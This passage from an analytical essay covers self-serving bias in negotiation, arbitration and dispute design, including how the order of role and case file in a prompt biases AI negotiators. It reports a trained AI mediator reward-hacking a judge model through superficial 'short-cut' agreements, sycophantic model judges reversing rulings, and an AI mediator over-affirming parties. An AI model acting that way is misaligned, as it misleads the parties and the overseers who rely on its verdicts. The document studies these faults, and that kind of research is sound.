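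Financial incentives do not explain the gap. Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their principal's result, and some the prospect of future business from their principal, but the scheme made no detectable difference to their private valuations. In a further experiment, every agent received the same flat fee, and the sellers' agents still gave higher valuations than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Agents who never met their principals seemed less partisan than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance.

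The agents knew that their role had affected them, but they badly underestimated by how much. In the first of these experiments, buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, when their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the other, 57 percent of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25 percent were. Moore and colleagues acknowledge an alternative explanation, that the agents may have been trying partly to stay consistent with their public advice. Even if they were, the finding would still matter in practice, because lawyers and accountants also have public positions to stay consistent with.

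In one test, 139 professional auditors each judged five ambiguous accounting problems, working either for the company in question or for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, and those working for the investor 21 percent. Half of the auditors worked out their own answer before they saw the company's, and this made no detectable difference. Making an independent valuation first apparently did not help people who already knew whom they worked for, though an improvement would have been hard to detect because the gap was only eight percentage points.

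In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) suggest why a role is hard to put aside. In their first experiment, 149 students in Bonn acted as interns for the prosecution or the defense in a case about money missing from a company safe. The file contained six pieces of evidence for guilt and six against. After spending 20 minutes sketching a pleading, each student predicted how a real court had decided the case and earned €5 if correct. Prosecution interns predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than defense interns, and on average thought guilt 16 points more likely.

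Engel and Glöckner explain this by coherence. People make sense of conflicting evidence by building the story that fits it best, and then they give more weight to evidence that supports the story and less to evidence that doesn't. The researchers could measure this shift because the students had rated similar evidence in unrelated everyday scenarios before they had a role. For example, students judged how far to trust a bystander who was 95 percent sure she had seen a particular person bring flowers for a colleague. When they later rated the evidence again, their ratings had moved toward their side, mainly because they gave less weight to the evidence against it.

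The early ratings covered only disguised elements of the case, so students had no overall judgment to defend when they learned their roles. In the 1995 study, the students who learned their roles late had already settled on a figure for the whole dispute. Spamann's classroom exercise is consistent with this explanation. In most semesters, his students had read and discussed the law of insider trading before they learned whom they would represent, but they received the case itself along with their role. Their predictions differed by side even more than those of an earlier class that had learned its roles five days ahead, before studying the law. The comparison was not randomized, and the earlier class also read a much longer extract from the court's opinion. Still, studying the law before learning their roles did not keep the students' predictions from differing by side. To benefit from learning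 its role late, a party probably has to judge the dispute itself first.

### The veil of ignorance

Delayed role assignment resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Someone who might end up at the bottom has a reason to avoid principles that are terrible for the people there.

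Rawls's parties choose principles, whereas the students valued a single case. Two people behind the veil might agree that an injured person should recover all proven losses, but later disagree by $40,000 about what the motorcyclist had proved. Two students could agree on $30,000 without sharing any principle, if one thought the rider was careless and the other thought the medical claim was inflated.

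Ignorance also has a different purpose in the two settings. People behind Rawls's veil still pursue their own interests but can't tell which principles would serve them. In the accident experiment, students who predicted the award were answering a question of fact, so not knowing their side only removed a distraction. The students were also free to abandon their figures when they bargained, whereas Rawls's parties must live by their principles once the veil lifts.

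Kriss, Loewenstein, Wang and Weber (2011) used Rawls's phrase in the title of a study on climate bargaining, but their method was closer to the accident experiment. They asked American and Chinese students how countries should share the cost of cutting emissions, and each group favored a division that was easier on its own country. The students already knew their nationality, so the researchers could not delay telling them their role. When the researchers instead disguised which countries were involved, the difference went away.

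### People usually know their side already

Disguising the case can work in a survey, but a litigant would recognize her own accident. Plaintiffs and defendants know their side from the day of the crash and will have gone over the events many times before they see a file. Their lawyers find out at the first phone call. A lawyer could ask a colleague to value the case without telling her who the client is, but the firm would then be relying on a neutral outsider's opinion, and the lawyer handling the case would be as partisan as before.

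A cooling-off period might help a little. Engel and Glöckner cite research in which similar distortions faded over time, and they suggest that role-induced bias might fade too. But a lawyer rarely gets such a break during a case, since she keeps arguing for the same client until the case ends.

### What the order of text changes in a model

A language model can judge a case before being told its role because it has no history with the dispute. Each new session starts from the same trained model, whose only information about the parties comes from its training and the prompt. A developer can therefore decide when, or whether, to tell a copy which side it is on.

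Developers usually tell an AI negotiator its role ("you represent the plaintiff") in the opening instructions, before the case file. The order matters because a language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and in the standard design its internal representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the role comes first, it can affect how the model represents every sentence of the file. If the role comes after the file, the model represents the file in exactly the same way for both sides.

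That doesn't make the valuation neutral, because the model draws on the file again when it writes its answer. If the role is in the prompt by then, the model can give more weight to the passages that favor its side. Let F be the file, R the role and V the valuation. When the role comes before the valuation, whether it stands before or after the file, the model draws V from a distribution that depends on both:

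p(V | F, R).

When the valuation comes before the role, the model draws it from

p(V | F),

which is the same for the plaintiff's agent and the defendant's agent. Any gap between their valuations is then due to chance, just as it was in the late group of students.

| Order of the text | Can the role affect how the model represents the file? | Can it affect the valuation? | Can it affect the bargaining? |
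|---|---|---|---|
| Role, file, valuation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File, role, valuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| File, valuation, role | No | No | Yes |
| A fresh copy writes the valuation; the negotiator then reads role, file and valuation | Yes, in the negotiator | No | Yes |

The last column is the same throughout because the model generates each new word from everything already in its input. Once the role is there, it can influence every later offer, argument and estimate. The principal wants some of this influence, since an agent has to know whom it represents. But the role can also affect how the agent uses a neutral figure. Suppose both agents have written that the award will probably be about $30,000. The plaintiff's agent might then reason that the estimate leaves out future medical costs and treat $30,000 as the least it should accept. The defendant's agent might dwell on the chance that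 the judge awards nothing and treat $30,000 as the most it should pay. They could then fail to agree even though they share the same estimate.

### Fresh copies and fixed valuations

A developer can give the case file, but not the role, to a separate session of the same model, then pass the valuation it writes to the copy that negotiates. This works even if the negotiator has known its side from the start, so developers don't have to rebuild an existing agent so that it learns its role later. Moore and colleagues' agents could not do the equivalent, because each was one person who had already served the client.

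The developer can also store the valuation outside the model and have an ordinary program enforce the limits that follow from it. If the valuation is $32,000 and settling would save each side $15,000 in fees, the plaintiff's program would reject any settlement under $17,000 and the defendant's would reject any over $47,000. The agents could still argue freely, but their reasoning could not change these limits.

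A fixed valuation goes out of date if the parties exchange new evidence. If the defendant produces a witness, for example, the plaintiff's agent ought to lower its forecast. But if the negotiator makes the revision, its role could influence the valuation again. Instead, the developer could give the file and the full transcript of the negotiation to another fresh copy of the model, without telling it which party it was working for.

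Removing the role does not remove random disagreement, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose both sides use the same model, its forecasts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10,000, and each agent relies on a single forecast. The gap between the two forecasts is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about $14,100 (√2 × $10,000). If settling would save each side $5,000, a deal is possible unless the plaintiff's forecast exceeds the defendant's by more than $10,000. By chance, about 24 percent of pairs would have a gap that large. If each side averaged the forecasts of 16 fresh copies, the standard deviation of the gap would fall to about $3,500, and about 0.2 percent of pairs would fail. Human negotiators can't use this method, because a person can't read a file 16 times as if for the first time.

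Averaging does not remove errors that the copies share. A model without a role can still lean toward plaintiffs in general, much as some of Cho and colleagues' summaries with no assigned role leaned toward one party. If both sides start from the same mistaken figure, they may settle easily, but one of them will get a worse deal than the evidence supports.

A copy can also infer its role from the file. A folder from the plaintiff's lawyer may contain a memo that refers to "our client", or many more documents from one side than the other. A developer who wants a neutral valuation has to remove such clues without also removing evidence that hurts the client.

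### Testing role order on models

No published experiment appears to have varied when bargaining language models learn their role. The nearest evidence comes from *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, where models decided more fairly when they could consult a copy of themselves that had not seen the biasing information. Those models made individual judgments, though, with no client to represent and no opponent.

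An experimenter could run the four orders in the table on the accident file or a similar one. Comparing the top two rows would show whether a role affects the valuation by changing how the model represents the file. But moving the role to the end also puts it closer to the answer, where it may have more influence. Repeating the role after the file in the role-first condition would control for this, because the two conditions would then differ only in whether the model had a role while it processed the file.

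In the conditions with a neutral valuation, the experimenter should ask each agent for a second, confidential forecast once it knows its role. If the plaintiff's agent then raises its forecast and the defendant's agent lowers its own, the role has biased their judgment even though the neutral figure is still in the prompt. In the 1995 experiment, the students who learned their roles late predicted the award before they had a side, and nobody asked them to predict it again before they bargained.

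Delaying the role can't help if the model learned to favor one side in training. A company might train an agent on the files of law firms that represent injured plaintiffs, or reward it over thousands of simulated negotiations in which it always played the seller. The bias would then be in the model's parameters, and every new copy would share it. Deleting the role from the prompt would only make the bias harder to notice, because the valuation would look neutral. Liang and Xu's models, for example, had stable habits as buyers and sellers that their prompts did not explain. A developer could check for a learned bias by giving the same files to the specialized model and the general model it was built from, and asking each to value the claims without a role. If the specialized model consistently values plaintiffs' claims more highly, the neutral valuation should come from the general one.

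## Assessment by a neutral third party

Each fresh copy of a model starts without a side, so it can supply a neutral view of a case. People who already have a side must get one from an outsider. A mediator helps the parties talk, an evaluator gives a non-binding opinion, and an arbitrator imposes a decision. They differ in what they can change:

| | The parties' beliefs | The information they share | The outcome |
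|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Only through questions and argument | Yes, by carrying facts and offers between the sides | Only if both sides agree |
| Evaluator | Yes, by giving a forecast that neither side wrote | Somewhat, because the opinion reveals which arguments worked on an outsider | Only if both sides agree |
| Arbitrator | Only in advance, as the parties guess the award | Little | Yes |

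In *Psychological Impediments to Mediation Success*, Korobkin describes an injury case he mediated in which the only question was whether the defendant had been negligent. The defendant's lawyer was 90 percent sure of winning, and the plaintiff's lawyer was 70 percent sure. Suppose the damages were $100,000 and settling would save each side $10,000. The plaintiff, expecting $70,000, would refuse anything under $60,000. The defendant, expecting to pay $10,000, would offer at most $20,000. Passing offers back and forth can't close that gap, because no deal suits both sides until their estimates of the plaintiff's chances, 70 and 10 percent, come within 20 points of each other.

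An evaluator works on those estimates directly. As before, let P and D be the awards that the plaintiff and the defendant predict. Let E be the evaluator's estimate, and suppose each side moves a share w of the way toward it. The plaintiff's prediction becomes P + w(E − P) and the defendant's becomes D + w(E − D), so the gap between them shrinks to

(1 − w)(P − D).

E has dropped out, so an evaluator can produce a settlement with a badly mistaken figure as long as both sides trust it equally, though the mistake will determine who gets the better deal. Both sides also have to trust the figure considerably. In the control group of Babcock and colleagues, the gap was $21,783, so if settling would save the pair only $10,000, each side would have to move at least 54 percent of the way to the evaluator's figure. A party who likes the figure will probably move further than one who doesn't, and a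 disappointed party can decide that the evaluator was biased.

Korobkin also says a mediator should seek a settlement only if some agreement would suit both parties better than trial once they saw the facts and risks accurately. If no such agreement exists, he counts an impasse as a success. He suspects that many mediators, perhaps most, push for settlement regardless, which produces false agreements.

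### Letting both sides think they will win

Loewenstein has proposed using the bias instead of removing it. Garth Sundem, who interviewed him for a book, explains in an article on Scientific American's former blog network that someone with a strong self-serving view of what is fair can hardly imagine an impartial person disagreeing. If both sides feel this way, both will accept an arbitrator, and the stronger the bias, the more readily they will accept.

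The article's example is a division of 20 poker chips, each worth $5 to one player and $20 to the other. One player will give up no more than eight chips and the other will take no fewer than twelve, so they are stuck. Each expects an arbitrator to agree with them, so both consent, and the arbitrator awards ten each. That is worth $50 to one player and $200 to the other. Sixteen chips against four would have given both players $80, and giving all 20 to the second player would have produced the largest total, $400. An honest arbitrator could defend any of these divisions, so the players have agreed on a person without agreeing on a rule. (Whether it helps to choose the arbitrator before a dispute takes shape is a question about procedure.)

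The drawback is that a party who expects to win in front of an arbitrator has less reason to settle. Suppose that a trial would cost each side $15,000 and arbitration $5,000, and that each side expects the same award from either. Both then prefer arbitration to trial however far apart their predictions are, because each expects the same award for $10,000 less. But the largest gap in predictions that a settlement can bridge is twice the cost each side would avoid, so it falls from $30,000 to $10,000:

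| Gap between the predictions | If the only fallback is trial | If arbitration is available |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Settle | Settle |
| $20,000 | Settle | Arbitrate, at a joint cost of $10,000 |
| $50,000 | Go to trial, at a joint cost of $30,000 | Arbitrate, at a joint cost of $10,000 |

Arbitration saves the last pair $20,000 and costs the middle pair $10,000. Total costs rise if, for each trial it prevents, arbitration draws in more than two pairs that would have settled. About 95 percent of civil disputes settle anyway, so the pairs it could draw in far outnumber the trials it could prevent.

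The proposal also conflicts with the other remedies. A plaintiff who has listed the weaknesses of her case has more reason to settle but less reason to welcome an arbitrator. Anyone designing a dispute process therefore has to choose between correcting the parties' optimism and relying on it to get them to accept arbitration.

### Compulsory arbitration in New Jersey

In 1985, New Jersey began sending car-accident lawsuits to arbitration before they could go to trial, which provided a test on real disputes. In *Alternative Adjudication* (1988), MacCoun, Lind and colleagues examined court records for more than 1,000 suits, some filed in 1983, before the program began, and some in 1985. They also surveyed about 300 litigants and 400 lawyers.

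The courts assigned about 68 percent of the suits to the program. The researchers detected no change in the trial rate, which was already under 5 percent and so had little room to fall, and no significant change in litigation costs. MacCoun and colleagues report that suits assigned to the program were significantly less likely to settle privately without a hearing and took significantly longer to finish. They conclude that the program gave people more access to hearings without making the system more efficient.

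The arithmetic above predicts this pattern, but the study compared suits filed in different years, so it can't rule out other causes. Delay or habit could also explain the pattern, since a lawyer with a hearing already scheduled may wait for it. Neither the records nor the survey measured what each side expected to win, so the study can't show that optimism kept people from settling.

New Jersey called the process arbitration, but a dissatisfied party could reject the award and demand a trial, so the award was closer to an evaluator's opinion. Parties appealed more than half of the awards, but very few of those appeals reached trial. The rest presumably settled with the award in mind. Litigants and lawyers rated the hearings favorably, and plaintiffs and their lawyers liked them more than defendants did, though people can value a hearing even when it saves no money.

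### Arbitrators who must pick one offer

When an arbitrator can choose any figure, both sides have a reason to exaggerate, because the award may fall midway between their figures. Final-offer arbitration removes that reason by having each side submit one figure and requiring the arbitrator to choose one of the two.

New Jersey used this system for police and firefighters, who could not legally strike. Suppose an arbitrator privately thinks a 6 percent raise is right and picks whichever offer is nearer. If the employer offers 3 percent and the union asks for 8, the arbitrator will pick 8 because it is closer to 6. If the employer had offered 5 percent, it would have won and paid three points less. An employer who is too sure that the arbitrator will share its view of a fair raise is likely to offer too little and lose.

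Ashenfelter and Dahl (2005), in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, collected 896 of these cases from 1978 to 1995. Employers won only about 40 percent of them, although in their model each side wins about half when both have accurate expectations. Many parties hired an expert, usually a lawyer, to prepare and present the case. Hiring one raised a side's chance of winning by around 22 to 30 percent. When employers hired one, the median gap between the two offers fell from over two percentage points to a little over one and a half.

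Ashenfelter and Dahl infer that the experts partly corrected the employers' self-serving expectations, leading them to offer more and win more often. These experts were on the employers' side and knew how arbitrators usually ruled. That is encouraging, because a party may accept unwelcome advice from its own lawyer that it would dismiss from an outsider.

But employers could have lost most cases without any bias. In an earlier analysis of the New Jersey system, Ashenfelter and Bloom attribute the unions' victories to impartial arbitrators who applied the same standards as in ordinary arbitration, where the arbitrator can choose any figure. They found that unions seemed considerably more averse to risk than employers. A union that fears losing will ask for less, and so win more often. Raises were lower on average under final-offer arbitration than under ordinary arbitration. Ashenfelter and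 Dahl's evidence that employers' offers rose when they hired experts is harder to explain this way, though employers who hired experts may have differed from those who didn't.

Whatever the experts corrected at first, they later became an expense that neither side could avoid. Both sides hired one in only about 30 percent of cases in 1978, but in about three-quarters by the mid-1990s. Ashenfelter and Dahl, in *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*, a later version of the study, report that the advantage of hiring an expert disappears completely when the opponent hires one too. Each side gains by hiring an expert whatever the other does, so both pay for one and end up with about the same chance of winning as if neither had.

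### Neutral does not mean halfway

The unions' high win rate before impartial arbitrators is one reason to doubt the poker example's assumption that a neutral outsider will land between the two sides. Dezső and Loewenstein (2019), in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, found a clearer reason in Vienna.

Their participants first labeled images for a fixed payment, but chance decided who received it. In one condition, a single coin flip decided which member of a pair was paid. In the other, each person had a separate coin flip, so a winner could be paired with a loser without having won at the loser's expense. Both then answered quiz questions that earned money for a common pot, and bargained over how to divide it. Before bargaining, each person stated what share of the pot would be fair.

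Pairs who had shared a coin flip reached impasse more often than pairs made up of a winner and a loser from separate flips. Losers thought the second division should compensate them for the first, while winners thought the first division was irrelevant.

Two months earlier, the researchers had described the experiment to people with no stake in it and asked them how to divide the pot fairly. When the pair shared a coin flip, these spectators gave the loser more than either the winner or the loser thought fair. When the flips were separate, the spectators agreed with the winners.

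So the impartial answer was not halfway between the parties' answers in either condition. Suppose a winner thinks the loser should get $10 of a $20 pot, the loser thinks $12 is fair and spectators say $13. An arbitrator who splits the difference awards the loser $11, which is $2 below the impartial figure. Each side could also shift the award by claiming a more extreme view of what is fair.

The spectators' answers are a poor guide to what justice requires because they are the average of one group's opinions. Dezső and Loewenstein cite research in which even people with no stake in a division disagreed about what was fair. The participants earned money for matching the spectators, so the "fair share" they named was partly a prediction of a neutral judgment, as it was in the original accident experiment. The bias therefore appeared in people who were trying to guess what a neutral person would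 say, as a party does when deciding whether to accept an arbitrator.

### Models as mediators

A language model could fill any of these roles at little cost, and simulations have begun to test how model disputants respond to a model in such a role. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentMediation, a simulation built from 330 real Chinese civil disputes. One model plays all the parties and the mediator. The mediator receives the established facts, drafts a solution, leads up to five rounds of bargaining and then makes a final proposal. A mediation succeeds only if every party accepts.

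Success depended mostly on how the researchers told the parties to behave. With DeepSeek-V3 in every role, the results were:

| Instruction to the parties | Mediations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| All compromise | 99% |
| All accommodate the other side | 97% |
| All avoid conflict | 37% |
| One party competes | 29% |
| All compete | 11% |

In a follow-up with 100 cases, the researchers let each party reconsider its strategy after every turn. Among competing parties, success rose from 18 to 44 percent with GLM-4-Plus but only from 8 to 9 percent with DeepSeek-V3. Reconsidering helped more consistently when the parties had been told to avoid conflict, raising success from 36 to 85 percent with DeepSeek-V3 and from 45 to 64 percent with GLM-4-Plus. Whether a stubborn agent becomes more willing to compromise in front of a mediator therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

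These parties were stubborn because their prompts told them to be. Chen and colleagues did not measure what the parties expected from a court or thought fair, so the simulation can't show whether a mediator narrows self-serving judgments. It also had no group without a mediator. The closest comparison removed one stage of the mediation at a time. Success fell from 92 to 61 percent without the closing stage, where the mediator makes a final proposal, which suggests that a concrete proposal matters. Legal experts judged the simulated mediations about as good as other experts' written reconstructions of 20 real ones, so the comparison did not use the real dialogue.

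Agreement can also be shallow. The accommodating parties accepted 97 percent of proposals but were slightly less satisfied than parties with no instructions. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in the mediators. The researchers rebuilt dialogues from 972 published Chinese cases, then had models mediate between simulated parties while another model judged whether the dispute was resolved. General-purpose models succeeded in 68 to 86 percent of cases. The researchers' own small model, trained for the task, reached 91 percent.

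One stage of that training rewarded the mediator according to the judge's verdict. This raised its success rate from 77 to 91 percent, but a separate measure of how far the parties' attitudes had shifted rose by only about 2 percent. Wei and colleagues describe "short-cut resolution", in which a mediator gets the parties to a superficial agreement that leaves some of their claims unaddressed, because the judge model accepts it. The training encouraged the same fault that Korobkin describes in mediators who are eager for a settlement.

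Live trials with people suggest that an AI mediator improves the conversation more than the result. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) added an AI facilitator to text chats among groups of three. The groups discussed a policy, divided money under unequal bargaining power, or chose a charity. One version of the facilitator followed instructions that experts had written for each task. The other followed rules that a model had derived from 432 earlier conversations, and the researchers tested it in 462 new ones.

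The model spoke about a quarter less often under its own rules than under the expert instructions, and participants reported less friction (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale). Agreement did not improve. Groups reached a deal in 89.6 percent of negotiations, against 90.3 percent with the expert instructions, and agreed on a charity 83.8 percent of the time, against 88.2 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers did not assign people to the two versions at random, and no group worked without a facilitator. But they note that AI facilitation also rarely improved consensus in earlier live studies, even though people liked it.

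A mediator can strengthen the parties' convictions. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, studied the private conversation a mediator holds with each party before the sides meet. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute among roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours, 20 with a system built on GPT-4o and 18 with professional mediators. The system inferred the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did. It also affirmed what students said in 36.6 percent of its messages, compared with 18.9 percent for the professionals.

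Before and after the conversation, the students rated how important each issue was to them. The average rating rose by 0.20 points on a five-point scale with the AI and fell by 0.36 with the professionals. Bergen and Kraus read the rise as a sign of entrenchment. A system that privately tells each roommate that their concerns are reasonable could send both into the meeting more certain. The experiment was small and no negotiation followed, so the effect on agreement is unknown. The fault looks correctable, because the system's rate of affirmation fell to 16.8 percent when the researchers told it to validate less and challenge vague answers.

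### How far an advocate can sway a model judge

A model that decides a dispute should respond to good arguments without simply ruling for the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how well models do this. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about them. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations then ruled on the cases.

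The researchers assigned the advocates at random, so each should win about half the time if the judge cares only about the merits. Persuadability is the distance from half. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n contests, it is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the score is 50/200, or 0.25, which means the stronger advocate wins 25 percentage points more often than chance. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time.

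Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the arguments, and in a separate test gave a judge only the argument against its own earlier ruling. Here are five of the judges, with the first column showing contests between the strongest and weakest advocates:

| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Ruling changed when the order was reversed | Ruling changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
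| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano reversed more than half of its rulings when the arguments changed places. It looks like the most independent judge in the first column, but it was probably too erratic to tell which argument was better. An advocate's low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the judge is even-handed. The larger models held their positions better against one-sided argument, which suggests they were judging the case for themselves.

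Some of the reversals are random. With no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time. At that rate, up to about 15 percent of pairs of runs would give different answers by chance, which is more than the 11 percent that differed when the order changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time without arguments, so its 18 percent reversal rate when the order changed is harder to attribute to chance.

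Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its ruling 55 percent of the time when the prompt included that ruling along with the opposing argument, compared with 11 percent when the ruling was left out. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. They think a hearing with both sides largely removes the problem, because the model has no single user to agree with. But mediators commonly meet each party alone, and a model that does the same may favor whichever party it has just heard.

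Because the choice of advocate affects the ruling, each party, like New Jersey's employers and unions, has an incentive to hire a better one. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 or nothing and the case is evenly balanced. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, having the best advocate against the weakest raises the plaintiff's chance of winning from 50 to about 72 percent, which adds about $22,000 to the claim's expected value. The defendant has the same incentive, and if both pay for the best advocate, the advantage cancels out. The effect should be smaller when the law clearly favors one side, but the cases tested were chosen to exclude such disputes.

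### When the judge and a party run on the same model

In Chen and colleagues' simulation, one model played every role. The same could happen in practice, because a few companies' models are likely to serve both the people in a dispute and whoever decides it.

If both sides have access to the arbitrator's model, they could find it easier to settle. Each agent could average the rulings of several fresh copies to predict the award. The two predictions would then nearly match, and both sides would do better to settle near the average award than to pay for arbitration. Neither side would be sure of winning, so Loewenstein's arrangement would lose its appeal, but they would also need it less.

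If only one side has the judge model, the arrangement is unfair, because that side can write 50 versions of its argument, try each on a private copy, and submit the version that wins most often, while the other side can't test its arguments on the judge at all. Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that the choice of argument can matter a great deal, and a party that can test arguments on the actual judge doesn't need to understand why one works.

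An evaluator that runs on the same model as the agents will probably repeat their errors. Its agreement will look like confirmation but add little beyond another sample from that model. An evaluator built by a different developer would be more likely to disagree, and the parties could then look into why. In New Jersey, unions and employers could also each strike three names from a list of seven arbitrators and rank the rest, which gave arbitrators a reason to avoid becoming known for favoring one side. Parties who must accept a particular model as evaluator have no such influence.

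A model judge may also favor its own writing, as models often do when they rate text. Suttle and Lillis's design could test whether this affects legal rulings, because GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all served as both advocates and judges, and every judge saw the same pairs of arguments. If GPT-5.1's arguments win more often when GPT-5.1 is the judge than when the other strong models are, the judge is favoring its own style or reasoning.

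Anyone who uses a model as an arbitrator can check for some of this in a given case by having it rule on the same file with the arguments in both orders, and again after another model has rewritten both arguments in the same plain style. If the rulings differ, the case is probably close enough, or the model inconsistent enough, that a person should decide it. Consistent rulings are weaker evidence of impartiality, because a model that generally favors employers would rule for them every time.

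## Agreeing on a procedure before stating positions

In procedure-first agreement, both parties bind themselves to a rule for reaching an outcome before either has worked out which outcome it wants. The rule might be a coin toss, a splitting formula or a named arbitrator. If the parties wait until a dispute has formed, they already have views about what they deserve. Listing weaknesses and delaying roles are meant to bring those views closer together. A procedure doesn't have to change anyone's views, because people who would never agree on a result may still agree on how to reach one.

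Agreeing on a procedure can settle a dispute that agreeing on a fairness principle leaves open. Two business partners who agree to split profits according to effort can still argue about who worked harder. If they instead agree that each will propose a split and they will use the average, they get an answer even if they disagree about who worked harder.

A procedure is binding if nobody can go back on it after seeing the result, usually because a court, a platform or a computer program enforces it. If it is non-binding, the losing side can still reject the result, so agreeing on the procedure only helps if losers tend to keep their word.

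### The midpoint rule in the accident case

In the accident experiments, a binding rule settled a case at the midpoint of the two students' sealed offers if the offers overlapped. The experimenters set this rule before bargaining began, so neither student could hold out for a formula that favored their own side.

Even so, 35 percent of the pairs who made no list of weaknesses in Babcock and colleagues' experiment never settled. The midpoint rule sets a settlement amount only when the two offers overlap. If a plaintiff insists on $45,000 and a defendant will pay no more than $30,000, the rule brings them no closer to a deal.

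The rule also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the plaintiff would accept anything above $20,000 and the defendant would pay up to $50,000. If both write their true limits, they settle at $35,000. If the plaintiff writes $40,000 instead, they settle at $45,000 and he gains $10,000. But if the defendant also understates her limit and writes $30,000, the offers no longer overlap and each side pays another $5,000 in fees. Babcock and colleagues used the same rule for every pair, so their results can't show whether it prevented more impasses than it caused.

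### A lottery between two deals

Unlike the midpoint rule, a lottery always produces a result. Suppose Ana and Ben can make one of two deals, and each prefers a different one:

| | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's preferred deal | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ben's preferred deal | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| No deal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Even lottery between the two deals, on average | 6.5 | 3 | 9.5 |

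Ana prefers a deal that gives her 8 and Ben 2, while Ben prefers one that gives her 5 and him 4. Each can defend their preference with a reasonable principle, since Ana's deal has the larger total and Ben's is better for whoever ends up worse off. If both insist, they get 1 each. If they agree beforehand to toss a coin, Ana gets (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 on average and Ben gets (2 + 4)/2 = 3, so both do better than with no deal.

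Ana might still refuse the coin if she expects Ben to give in. If she never gives in herself, she gets 8 if Ben does and 1 if he doesn't. If the chance that Ben gives in is q, holding out is worth 8q + (1 − q) = 1 + 7q on average, which is more than 6.5 only if q is above 79 percent. By the same reasoning, Ben should hold out only if he thinks the chance that Ana will give in is above 67 percent. They can both believe the odds favor holding out, even though they can't both be right, since someone convinced that her principle is the only reasonable one may well expect the other side to give in.

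The loser of this toss has little reason to walk away. If the coin lands on Ana's deal, Ben gets 2, which is more than the 1 he gets without a deal. He might threaten to leave in the hope of reopening the question, but leaving would make him worse off. A lottery in which the loser gets nothing is much harder to enforce.

Ana and Ben could also argue about the odds. Let p be the chance of Ana's deal. Compared with no deal, Ana then gains 4 + 3p on average and Ben gains 3 − 2p. Bargaining theorists have proposed several ways to choose p:

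| Principle for setting the odds | Chance of Ana's deal | Ana's average payoff | Ben's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the total | 100% | 8 | 2 |
| Use an even coin | 50% | 6.5 | 3 |
| Give each the same fraction of their largest possible gain | 39% | 6.17 | 3.22 |
| Maximize the product of the two gains | 8% | 5.25 | 3.83 |
| Favor whoever ends up worse off | 0% | 5 | 4 |

For example, the product of the gains is (4 + 3p)(3 − 2p) = 12 + p − 6p², which is largest when p is 1/12, or about 8 percent. Ana does better in higher rows and Ben in lower ones, so they could quarrel over the odds just as they did over the deals. The main advantage of an even coin is that people can agree on it without any calculation.

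### When each side can predict which rule favors it

Once Ana and Ben have seen the payoffs, they can tell which deal each rule would lead to. Ana will argue for maximizing the total and Ben for protecting the worse-off party, so agreeing on a procedure will be no easier than agreeing on a deal.

Agreeing on a rule is easier if the parties choose it earlier. Suppose two firms expect to have a dispute like this one but don't know which of them will be in Ana's position. If q is now a firm's chance of being in that position, maximizing the total is worth 8q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 6q to the firm, and favoring the worse-off party is worth 5q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + q. The firm therefore prefers to maximize the total if q is above 40 percent. The other firm's chance is 1 − q, so both firms prefer that rule only if q is between 40 and 60 percent. If one firm becomes 70 percent sure that it will be in Ana's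 position, the other will want the rule that favors the worse-off party.

Firms that choose a rule before they know their positions can do better than the even lottery. If each firm is equally likely to end up in either position, it can expect 5 from maximizing the total, 4.75 from the even lottery and 4.5 from favoring the worse-off party. This comparison assumes that the firms care only about average payoffs. A firm that could not survive a payoff of 2 would reasonably choose the rule that protects the worse-off party, as people might behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

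In *Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) tested what happens when people know which procedure suits them. Two students competed for a prize of 100 tokens. Each could spend non-refundable tokens on a fight, and their chance of winning depended on their spending and on a strength assigned by the experimenters. Before fighting, they could agree to award the prize by a binding coin toss, which would give each an average of 50 tokens.

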